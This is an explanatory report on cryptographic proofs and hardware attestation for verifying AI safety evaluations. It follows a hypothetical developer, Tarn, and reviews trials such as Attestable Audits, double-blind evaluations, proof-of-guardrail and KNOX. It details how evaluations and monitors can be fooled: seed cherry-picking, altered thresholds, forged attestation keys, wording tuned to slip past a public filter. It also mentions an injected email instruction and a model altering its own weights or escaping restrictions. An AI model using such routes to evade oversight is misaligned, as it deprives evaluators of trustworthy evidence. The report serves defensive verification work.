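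Even in this order, the test data may not be independent enough. Suppose the evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from a public pool of 1,000. Tarn can't predict the selection, but it can train on the whole pool. The guarantee still holds for the pool, but it doesn't cover attacks outside it, so the evaluator needs a private pool or new tasks.

Reusing tasks has a similar effect. When a model runs on Tarn's own servers, Tarn can read each task as it arrives and prepare Tarn-4 for its reuse. Luck and colleagues see three ways around this, all with drawbacks. Auditors can keep collecting fresh data, use more advanced cryptography to hide the data even during the audit, or audit continuously on users' requests. Some properties don't fit the template. For example, a proof that the company protected personal data during training depends on training data that the company chose, so a fresh test set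 doesn't help.

### Statement, witness and proof

Step 5 calls for a zero-knowledge proof of inference, inference being the run that turns a prompt into an answer. The prover, Tarn, and the verifier, the evaluator, both know the *statement*. Only Tarn knows the *witness*, the secret data that makes the statement true. For a single answer they might be:

```
Statement:  commitment com, prompt x, random seed s, answer y
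Witness:    weights W, random value r
Claim:      com = Commit(W; r)   and   y = F(W, x, s)
```

F is the exact procedure that computes an answer from the weights, the prompt and the seed. The same W has to satisfy both equations, which ties the answer to the committed model. Tarn can't use the declared weights for the first equation and a more cautious model's weights for the second.

A proof system is *complete* if an honest prover with a valid witness always convinces the verifier. It is *sound* if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. Tarn's case needs a stronger form, *knowledge soundness*, which means that anyone who convinces the verifier must hold a witness. A proof that suitable weights merely exist would mean very little. There are far more possible weight files than hashes, so other weights that match com almost certainly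 exist, although nobody can find them.

It may seem impossible to check a computation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and a random test can check a multiplication cheaply. Suppose Tarn claims that A × B = C. After Tarn has fixed C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers v and compares A(Bv) with Cv:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    v = | 2 |
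    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |        | 3 |

Bv = (28, 38)    A(Bv) = (104, 236)    Cv = (104, 236)
```

If Tarn had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 239 and the check would fail. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, multiplying by the textbook method takes 125 billion small multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. The check can miss a wrong C if the choice of v is unlucky. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 2³¹, the chance of this is about one in two billion, and real systems make it far smaller.

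This simple check requires the verifier to have A and B, which may be secret. Many systems therefore use the *sumcheck protocol*, which reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about one value computed from each matrix at a random point. Tarn then opens those values from its commitment, and a zero-knowledge system masks anything that would reveal the weights.

The order of steps also matters inside the proof, because if Tarn knew v before it fixed C, it could construct a false C that passes. In practice, software computes the random choices by hashing everything the prover has committed to so far, so nobody has to be online to send them, and anyone can check the proof years later.

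### An integer copy of the model

The proof works only if F is exact. Ordinary AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally that changes the next word the model generates, and then everything after it. Most provers avoid this by converting the model to use only whole numbers.

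Integer versions of a model match the original to varying degrees. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Integer versions of two newer models scored at most 1.7 percentage points below the originals on benchmarks of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, uses an integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched the integer model's first choice at every token.

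For a safety test, the integer copy is best treated as a separate model. Knowledge and mathematics scores are weak evidence of whether it refuses the same requests as the original, and a refusal can depend on the first few words of an answer. Tarn would have to declare the integer version, test it and also serve it to customers, because otherwise the proof would describe a model that nobody uses. Serving it looks feasible, at least at this size, since Solberg's integer model generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version when handling one request, and at 79% of its speed when handling 32 at once.

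### What a proof costs

Until recently, proofs took too long to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose compiler that took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, and zkLLM, a 2024 system designed for language models, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B. It also repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. That estimate is probably far too high, because it assumes a full pass for every token. A prover that already has the finished answer can process all its tokens in one pass, as Sable does.

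Even so, proving has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama 4 model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

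| System | Model | Reported proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds for one pass | *DiFR* |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Infobae |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Help Net Security |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |

The developers of the two newest systems measured the speeds themselves. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so proving it takes less computation than its size suggests. Speed also depends heavily on hardware and software. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a prover running on ordinary processors took 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model from 2019.

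Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as a fast conventional system for the same work, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports a ratio of 41 to 50 for Sable, measured against his own engine running the same integer model. Because the baselines differ, these ratios don't show which prover is more efficient.

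Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them completely, so he intends Sable for open models.

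Ticong explains that FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, so nearly all of the 110 tokens a second are text the model read rather than wrote. Anthropic also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed, but according to Solberg this mode applies a looser rule than "the model's first choice". Infobae notes that Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model, hasn't published its code.

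Tarn's test allows up to 64,000 tokens in each of 1,000 attempts, or 64 million tokens at most. At the speed Sable reached on 16,384-token sequences, proving them all would take one graphics processor about 18 days and cost roughly $1,100 at the price Solberg uses. The actual cost would be higher, since long sequences cost disproportionately more to prove and Tarn-3 may well be larger than Qwen2.5-32B, but a developer could afford several times that amount for a one-off evaluation. Sequence length is a harder obstacle than cost, because Sable's longest measured sequence is 16,384 tokens and FlashProve stops at 1,024, which is too short for almost any hacking exercise.

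Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree, so people still have to check that by hand. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the model's weights. It hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

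### What the statement leaves out

A proof establishes only the claim in its statement. In the simplest version, that claim covers the weights, the prompt, the seed and the answer. A system prompt is covered if it is part of x. Otherwise, the statement needs a separate commitment to it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a broader statement, in which the provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The design also works with ordinary floating-point models, because it checks a random sample of the computation and allows for rounding. The tradeoff is that, with the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of an answer's tokens and still pass every time.

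Song's limit is loose because a tighter one takes many more checks. If half of the computation is bad, each random check misses the problem with probability 1/2, so 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is small enough even if a provider can try 2⁶⁴ times. The design checks three separate groups of items, for a total of 315 checks. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song designed the default to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. It is much too loose for a safety test, where changing one sentence could turn a completed attack into a refusal.

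The evaluator also has to supply the seeds, and the statement has to include them, because at temperature 1.0 the same prompt can lead to an attack on one run and a refusal on the next. Suppose Tarn chooses the seeds, runs every attempt twice and submits the safer answer. If the two runs are independent, a model that completes 2.8% of its attacks appears to complete only 0.028², or about 0.08%. Every proof is still valid, because the committed model did produce every submitted answer. Sable can prove sampling from a fixed seed, but FlashProve doesn't check sampling. Solberg adds that FlashProve's check accepts a reply that was cut short as if it were a complete, shorter one, so the proof wouldn't reveal that Tarn had used a limit of 4,000 tokens instead of the declared 64,000.

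Song leaves external safety classifiers out of the first version, though a provider could commit to a classifier and prove its runs in the same way. The proof would also have to show that the classifier scored this answer and that the system blocked it if the score was 0.80 or above. Monitor coverage is harder to prove, because Tarn can prove that a monitor read a given session but not that there were no other sessions.

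The proof doesn't show whether tool outputs are genuine. When Tarn-3 runs a command, the result comes back as text, which the proof treats as part of the input, so the proof would still be valid if someone had edited that text. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs. The proof also can't show whether the machine had access to the open internet, since the same weights and input give the same answer either way.

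A proof of inference also doesn't show where or when the computation took place. Song describes it as proving possession of a valid record of the computation, which a provider could also produce afterwards. The proof still links the answer to the weights, but it can't describe the server on which the test ran. A signed report from the server's processor can show what software the server loaded, and it takes much less computation than a proof, but readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

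## Hardware attestation of a running configuration

Many server processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, which isolates and encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read or change it. If Tarn runs its March test in an enclave, the evaluator can compare the processor's signed report with the declaration before sending any tasks.

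Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) for cloud customers who don't want to rely on their provider's honesty. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dishonest provider could read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and return false results. The paper argues that with a TEE, the provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to do either. In a safety test, the developer's honesty is in doubt, and the developer may also own the server.

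### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

*Remote attestation* works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it. The result is the *measurement*.
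3. The evaluator sends the server a *nonce*, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and details such as its firmware version.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the nonce against the one it sent. It then compares the measurement with the *reference value*, the measurement that the declared software should produce.

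The order in step 2 stops a tampered layer from vouching for itself. One common method keeps a running hash in a protected register, which software can extend but not overwrite:

```
R1 = H(R0 ‖ H(firmware))
R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(operating system))
R3 = H(R2 ‖ H(application))
```

H is a hash function and R0 is all zeros. If Tarn alters the operating system, the firmware hashes the altered version into R2 before that version runs, and nothing the operating system does later can restore the old value. The chain usually starts with code in read-only memory that no earlier layer has measured, so the evaluator depends on the manufacturer for that code.

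Without the nonce, Tarn could save a genuine report from a correctly configured server and present it again a week later. A nonce created on 8 March shows that the processor signed the report on or after that day. The measurement in the report may still be older, because the processor can sign on 8 March a measurement taken when the server started on 2 March.

The enclave also creates a new key pair when it starts, puts the public key in the report, and keeps the private key in protected memory. The evaluator encrypts the tasks with the public key, and the enclave signs its answers with the private key. Without these steps, Tarn could answer the evaluator's challenge with one server and run the test on another. If the private key never leaves the enclave, an answer signed with it on the last day also shows that nobody restarted the enclave with different software.

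The link between an attestation report and an encrypted connection is hard to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of making it. None stopped an attack in which a user checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting data to a malicious one. The protocol mainly checks which software is running and doesn't establish where the server is.

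### Who checks the report

The IETF's terms for the parties come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334. They fit Tarn's test as follows:

| RATS role | Task | In Tarn's test |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | Tarn's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The registry that holds the March declaration |
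| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The evaluator, or a specialist service |
| Relying party | Decides whether to act on the result | A regulator or customer |

One organisation can fill several roles, but some combinations make the attestation useless. If Tarn supplied the reference values after the test, it could measure whatever it had run and publish the result as the expected value.

RATS describes two ways to get evidence to a verifier. In the *passport model*, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the *background-check model*, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier of its own choice. The passport model is convenient for the public because thousands of readers can check one signature, but they have to trust a verifier that Tarn may have chosen.

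*Remote Attestation*, the AI company Cohere's guide to its encrypted hosting service, describes both ways of checking a processor's evidence. On servers with AMD processors, software on the customer's side checks the evidence itself. On Intel servers, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for only a few minutes.

A short-lived token is less suited to a record that somebody may want to check in ten years than to a live connection, so Tarn's evaluator should keep the evidence, the certificates and the nonce. A later reader also needs a reason to believe that the nonce was new on 8 March, because only the party that chose it can be sure of that from the nonce alone. The evaluator can provide that reason by deriving the nonce from that morning's newest Bitcoin block and filing the signed report with the registry the same day.

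### Reproducible builds

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. Publishing the source code isn't enough, because the processor hashes the compiled program, and compiling the same source twice often gives different bytes. The build tools may record the time, folder names or the order in which they found the files.

A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets the same bytes and therefore the same measurement. Trask and colleagues explain that without one, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software. One honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

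The processor's lowest firmware layers are closed source, so only the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this, partly because users already rely on the manufacturer's signature. They add that every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

Trask and colleagues' own trial, on a Google model in Google's cloud, also fell short in higher layers. The operating system is open source and its reference values are public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because they take private signing keys as inputs. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report, so the same company built the model, hosted the enclave and helped check the evidence. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits, which leave a reader who distrusts Google with weaker evidence than the general scheme could provide.

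Some of Tarn's code will be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. This keeps the evaluator's tasks from leaking, but it wouldn't reveal whether the hidden code makes Tarn-3 more cautious than usual, because code can do that using only ordinary arithmetic functions.

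Model weights can't have a reproducible build, because training the same model twice on the same data usually produces different weights. This matters little for Tarn's test, since the hash from March identifies the exact files. But the hash doesn't show how Tarn trained the model or whether the training data included the test tasks.

In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) used a Trusted Platform Module, a security component in most servers that stores measurements, to tie the declared code and data of a training run to the resulting weights. Their proof of concept worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on publicly available data, and no third party had audited it.

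### Joining the declaration to the measurement

In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, the list of approved hashes that the agency signs and logs in advance is a *reference manifest*. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a measurement M over the program, the model weights, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings. It then produces a signed report A:

A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)

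A verifier independent of the agency compares M with the manifest. If an employee has loaded a different rubric, even by mistake, M won't match.

The design then links this check to individual results. For each application, the enclave hashes the model's complete input and its output. It bundles these hashes with M, A, the output itself and a hash of the applicant's original file, and signs the bundle with a key that exists only for that session. An appeal board can later use the bundle to check that the approved model and rubric were used and that nobody changed the scores. It can also compare the file hash with the applicant's submission.

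Tarn can't copy this design directly, because a public list of plain hashes would let outsiders guess its classifier threshold. Birkholz and colleagues likewise recommend considering whether reference values should be confidential, since they can give attackers insight into a system's defences. Tarn can instead use the Merkle tree from its March declaration. It can give the enclave all eight items with their random values, and a small open-source program inside can recompute the root and include it in the signed report. The evaluator can then compare this root with the one from March without seeing the threshold.

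The program must also configure the server from the same files it hashes. Otherwise Tarn could supply the declared threshold for hashing and run the server with a different one. Anyone can read the source code to check that the program does this, provided the build is reproducible.

The manifest has to list the exact software as well as the eight items, so Tarn must finish building its server image before 1 March. A security patch on 5 March would change the measurement, so Tarn would have to file a dated amendment.

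### The eight items in the enclave

Suppose Tarn runs the model, the classifier and the monitor's software inside the enclave, under the open-source program. The signed report can then cover the declaration to the following extent:

| Item | Measured? | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the program hashes the files as it loads them | How Tarn trained them |
| System prompt | Yes, if the program inserts the hashed text itself | Extra text that arrives as part of a request |
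| Sampling settings | Yes, if individual requests can't override them | Nothing important |
| Classifier version and threshold | Yes, if the classifier runs inside the enclave | Whether it blocks the right things |
| Monitor coverage | Partly: the rule that selects sessions | Sessions on other servers; whether staff respond to alerts |
| Tools | Partly: the list of tools and the code that calls them | Whether an outside tool returns genuine results |
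| Network access | Partly: the rules inside the enclave | Firewalls and routers elsewhere |
| Evaluation protocol | Mostly not: only scoring code that runs inside | Excluded results and the choice of tasks |

If the engineer leaves the threshold at 0.60, the program computes a different hash for item 4, so the root no longer matches and the evaluator can stop before the test begins. A mismatched root doesn't show which item is wrong, but Tarn can reveal the eight leaf hashes to narrow it down.

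Attestation would miss other departures in Tarn's example. If somebody dropped 50 tasks after seeing the results, every signature would remain valid. The misconfigured router in AISI's December test was outside the server that ran the model, so even a flawless report from that server wouldn't have shown the error.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's measurement doesn't cover. In RATS terms, the server is a *composite device*, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead part collects it. Cohere gathers evidence from both kinds of processor and confirms that debugging is off on both, since debugging features could let an operator see inside them. Attesting a model spread over many servers requires evidence from all of them, and Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next step.

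### What can change after launch

A measurement describes software at the moment it was loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote login service with its firewall disabled. An administrator could log in and change the code after the evaluator had received a valid report. The measured image therefore has to leave out remote login, keyboard and screen access, and most ways of sending data out.

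They also speculate that attestation could help in tests of very advanced models. If a model tried to change its own weights or escape its restrictions, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. A start-up measurement can't detect this, as their login example shows, so the enclave would have to measure itself repeatedly during the test, with code that the model couldn't reach.

Some designs deliberately load software after the measurement. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, wanted to let developers prove that an AI agent runs behind a particular safety filter without revealing how the agent works. The processor measures an open-source program that contains the filter. This program then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover, so the user gets evidence about the filter but not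 about the agent.

This is a reasonable trade-off, but if the agent can execute commands inside the enclave, it might get around the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompt text as late input, with nothing executable in it. For Tarn, it is safer to load nothing that the program hasn't hashed first.

Calls to outside services are a larger gap in their system. The agent's language model and the model behind their content filter both run on somebody else's servers. The attested code specifies which service to call and can check that it reached the genuine one, but the hardware report can't show which weights produced the answer. If Tarn's enclave sent each answer to a classifier elsewhere in the company, the evaluator would have to take item 4 on trust unless that server produced its own evidence.

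The measured code may also contain mistakes. If a bug made the approved program skip the classifier for very long answers, the program's measurement would still match every time. Reproducible builds help catch such a bug only if somebody reads the source. If Tarn puts more software in the enclave, the report covers more of the configuration, but reviewers have more code to read.

### Attacks with physical access

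Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret and the protected memory working as designed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections on widely used hardware.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers whose official status was fully trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a convincing report for any software, including software that runs without protection. The team also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running work outside the protected environment, and presented another computer's attestation as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000.

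In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues reached a similar result in *DDRop*, forging attestation reports on Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install a device that costs under $200. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

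The manufacturers don't dispute these findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the day the attack became public, says physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and, for another attack, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies also told the DDRop researchers that their attack falls outside the threat model. A simple software patch isn't feasible for DDRop, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

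This position is consistent, since Intel and AMD sell protection against a host's software and expect the data centre to guard the machines. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many users adopt TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. A safety test in Tarn's own data centre has the same problem, because Tarn controls the software, can open the server, and has a reason to want a good result. A valid report from such a server is still useful evidence that there were no honest mistakes like the 0.60 threshold and no cheating by staff who never touch the hardware, but it is weak evidence if the company is willing to tamper with its own servers.

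Chuang and colleagues describe two countermeasures that some operators have begun to adopt. Users can require evidence that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or accept reports only from particular processors known to be in safe places. Birkholz and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that a verifier may want to trust only specific devices, because physical possession makes several attacks possible.

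For Tarn, this means running the test on a machine that it can't open. Moving the enclave to the evaluator's building would instead let the evaluator attack the hardware and perhaps steal the weights, so a data centre that neither of them owns seems better. The registry can record the processor's identity along with the declaration.

### Flaws that manufacturers can fix

Some attacks need no physical access, and manufacturers treat these differently from physical attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw called Fabricked in April 2026. Using only software, a malicious cloud host could exploit it to read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. The Hacker News (2026) describes two more SEV-SNP flaws, Mior and Skyfall, which can be exploited only with control of the software that manages virtual machines. AMD listed fixes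 dated 12 August, and planned to send server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

Verifiers can require a server to run patched firmware. The key that signs the report depends on the processor's security versions, so a server can't report old firmware as new, and the evaluator can reject anything below a chosen version. This works only for disclosed flaws that the manufacturer has fixed. If firmware used for a report signed in March is found to be vulnerable in April, the report remains doubtful, because installing the fix doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw during the test.

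The record holder can limit the damage from keys stolen later. If someone extracts the server's signing key in June, they can produce a false report for the March test with the correct nonce and a valid signature. But if the evaluator filed the original report with the registry on 8 March, the forgery won't match the dated copy.

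## Trials of attested evaluations and safeguards

Since 2024, several teams have run AI evaluations or safety filters inside enclaves. Most trials were small, and each attested a different part of the run, so a valid signature from one can prove much less than a signature from another.

### A score that follows the model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to carry a test result all the way from the auditor to the customer. It has three protocols:

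1. *Prepare.* The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions and signs the two hashes together, so outsiders can check that the copy came from that model.
2. *Audit.* The developer sends encrypted weights to a new enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test, publishes a single overall score with an attestation, and shuts down.
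3. *Inference.* The enclave that serves customers fetches the earlier attestations from a transparency log and stops if the hash of the loaded model doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signature over the model's hash, the customer's prompt, the answer and the audit score.

A one-off test can't ensure that the developer will later serve the same model. The third protocol lets customers check a signature to confirm that an answer came from the model named in the audit.

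For their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to 4 bits per weight and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, news summaries and responses to toxic messages. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, while a 16-bit version of the model on a graphics processor produced 202. At the enclave's speed, the 64 million tokens that Tarn's test allows would take a little over 13 months.

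The enclave itself caused little of this delay. The same compressed model reached only 2.04 tokens a second on four unprotected processor cores.

Hashing the test code also fixes the scoring rule. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, or 57.4% after excluding answers the software couldn't read. An auditor who had committed to one of these rules couldn't switch to the other after seeing the results.

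Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation in their audit protocol covers the score, but in the published pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test. The score is sent separately, so someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this. The paper also leaves out the details of replay protection, which a real system would need.

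The design lets a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and then serve the full model with the copy's score attached. The signed pair of hashes proves where the copy came from, but not that the two behave alike. In the trial, the 16-bit model got 58.9% on the knowledge questions, partly because it could also read longer inputs. The two versions gave toxic answers to 12 and 13 of the 500 toxicity prompts. That is reassuring for this benchmark, but 500 prompts can't show whether compression changes rarer and more serious failures.

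### A private model and a private test

Schnabl and colleagues used public models and benchmarks, so no secrets were at risk. The same was true of an earlier trial, in 2024, in which AISI and Anthropic shared an enclave on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own model, and AISI supplied questions from a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as, to its authors' knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations. OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the trial.

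According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the run took under two hours once the model and data were in place, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. The sample had only five rows, according to Trask and colleagues, so the trial was mainly a rehearsal of the procedure.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which each side had material to keep private. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, supplied prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered topics such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test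 with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which each party uploads its code and private files, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special privileges. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw Google's weights and that Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

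That is progress for evaluators, who usually have to send their questions to the developer in readable form. But the evidence about which software ran is weaker. Some of the model's code used Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones was too much work for the project, so the partners couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds, and Google helped to verify the report.

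The pilot provides no public evidence about the model's safety either, because Trask and colleagues report no safety scores. AVERI's staff judged the responses themselves, which makes sense for subtle harms. But the enclave's report can't cover their judgements, so anyone relying on a future score from this set-up would have to trust AVERI's scoring, as with any human audit.

Trask and colleagues also don't describe a check that the weights in the enclave were the ones behind Google's public service. In their procedure, the parties verify the enclave before loading the weights, so the start-up measurement alone can't identify the model. This matters more for verifying a declaration like Tarn's than for keeping the prompts secret, which was the pilot's purpose.

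Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one developer tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best one. Attested runs therefore need the same limits or counts as declarations.

### A genuine filter that misses unsafe messages

A company may want to prove that it is running a particular safeguard without submitting its model to a full audit. Jin and colleagues built their proof-of-guardrail system for this purpose and tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on Nitro Enclaves.

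The team simulated three kinds of cheating. It changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, one byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verifying the reports exposed every change. This shows that the software worked, but hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes. The team didn't simulate the harder attacks it warns about, such as an agent that runs commands inside the enclave to get around the filter.

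The filter itself did much worse. Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on real chatbot conversations. It caught 54% of the unsafe cases, and about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A second safeguard, which checks facts through web searches, caught 81% of the false answers but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

The system could still issue a valid proof that the filter had run on the 46% of unsafe cases that Llama Guard missed. Stronger cryptography wouldn't prevent these misses, because they come from the classifier.

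Publishing the filter's code can even make the filter easier to defeat. A dishonest developer can test wording against the public filter until something gets through, then attach genuine proofs to the harmful answers. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They suggest that users accept proofs only for filters that the research community has tested and recommends. This seems sensible, but people must still judge whether a filter is adequate.

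Another weakness of the chat demonstration is that it signs only the answer, while the full design signs the user's question and the answer together. A developer could therefore take a signed "Yes, that dose is safe" from one conversation and show it to someone who had asked about a different medicine.

### Checking an agent's actions

A filter that reads text can miss harm an agent does through tools. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (October 2026) presented a system that checks what an agent does at each step and keeps a signed record. They designed it for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them.

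Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report and email the summary to an auditor. KNOX handles this in three stages:

1. A planning model reads the request before the agent has seen any outside text. It lists the expected tool calls in order, and the system adds the rules that apply, such as which system calls (requests to the operating system) the tools may make. The enclave signs this policy.
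2. A monitor inside the enclave compares each proposed tool call with the next one on the list. If the report contains hidden text telling the agent to email a stranger, the call won't match and the monitor blocks it.
3. The monitor records every action and decision in a chain of hashes, and the enclave signs the end of the chain.

The chain works like the running hash of a server's start-up software:

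c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of the i-th record. Deleting, changing or reordering any record changes the final value, so several regulators can check the whole session later from a single hardware signature. The records also include the hashes of the models used for planning, acting and judging.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX using three open models as agents, with tools from 40 simulated services that returned placeholder text. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that matched it. The system counts any departure from the plan as a violation, which makes this result less impressive. KNOX suits an office task with predictable steps but would be a poor fit for Tarn's hacking test. An agent that probes a network chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one, so no planner could list the commands beforehand.

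The system-call rules look more useful for such a test. In 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the forbidden actions. It can't detect calls that a tool makes while the tool is running, so Duddu and colleagues also used Linux's built-in filters. Together, the monitor and filters prevented all of the forbidden actions.

Privacy law was harder to enforce, since comparing hashes can't determine whether a hospital may send a patient's results to an insurer. KNOX therefore uses another language model as a judge. The judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the lawful ones. The attestation identifies the judge and records its decision, so a regulator can at least test the same judge independently.

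The most important gap concerns the Linux filters that enforce the signed policy's list of permitted system calls. The hardware report doesn't show that the software installed them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the filters to the enclave's measurements. Until somebody does this, KNOX provides good evidence of which rules were declared but weaker evidence that they were in force, which is a small version of the problem it is meant to solve.

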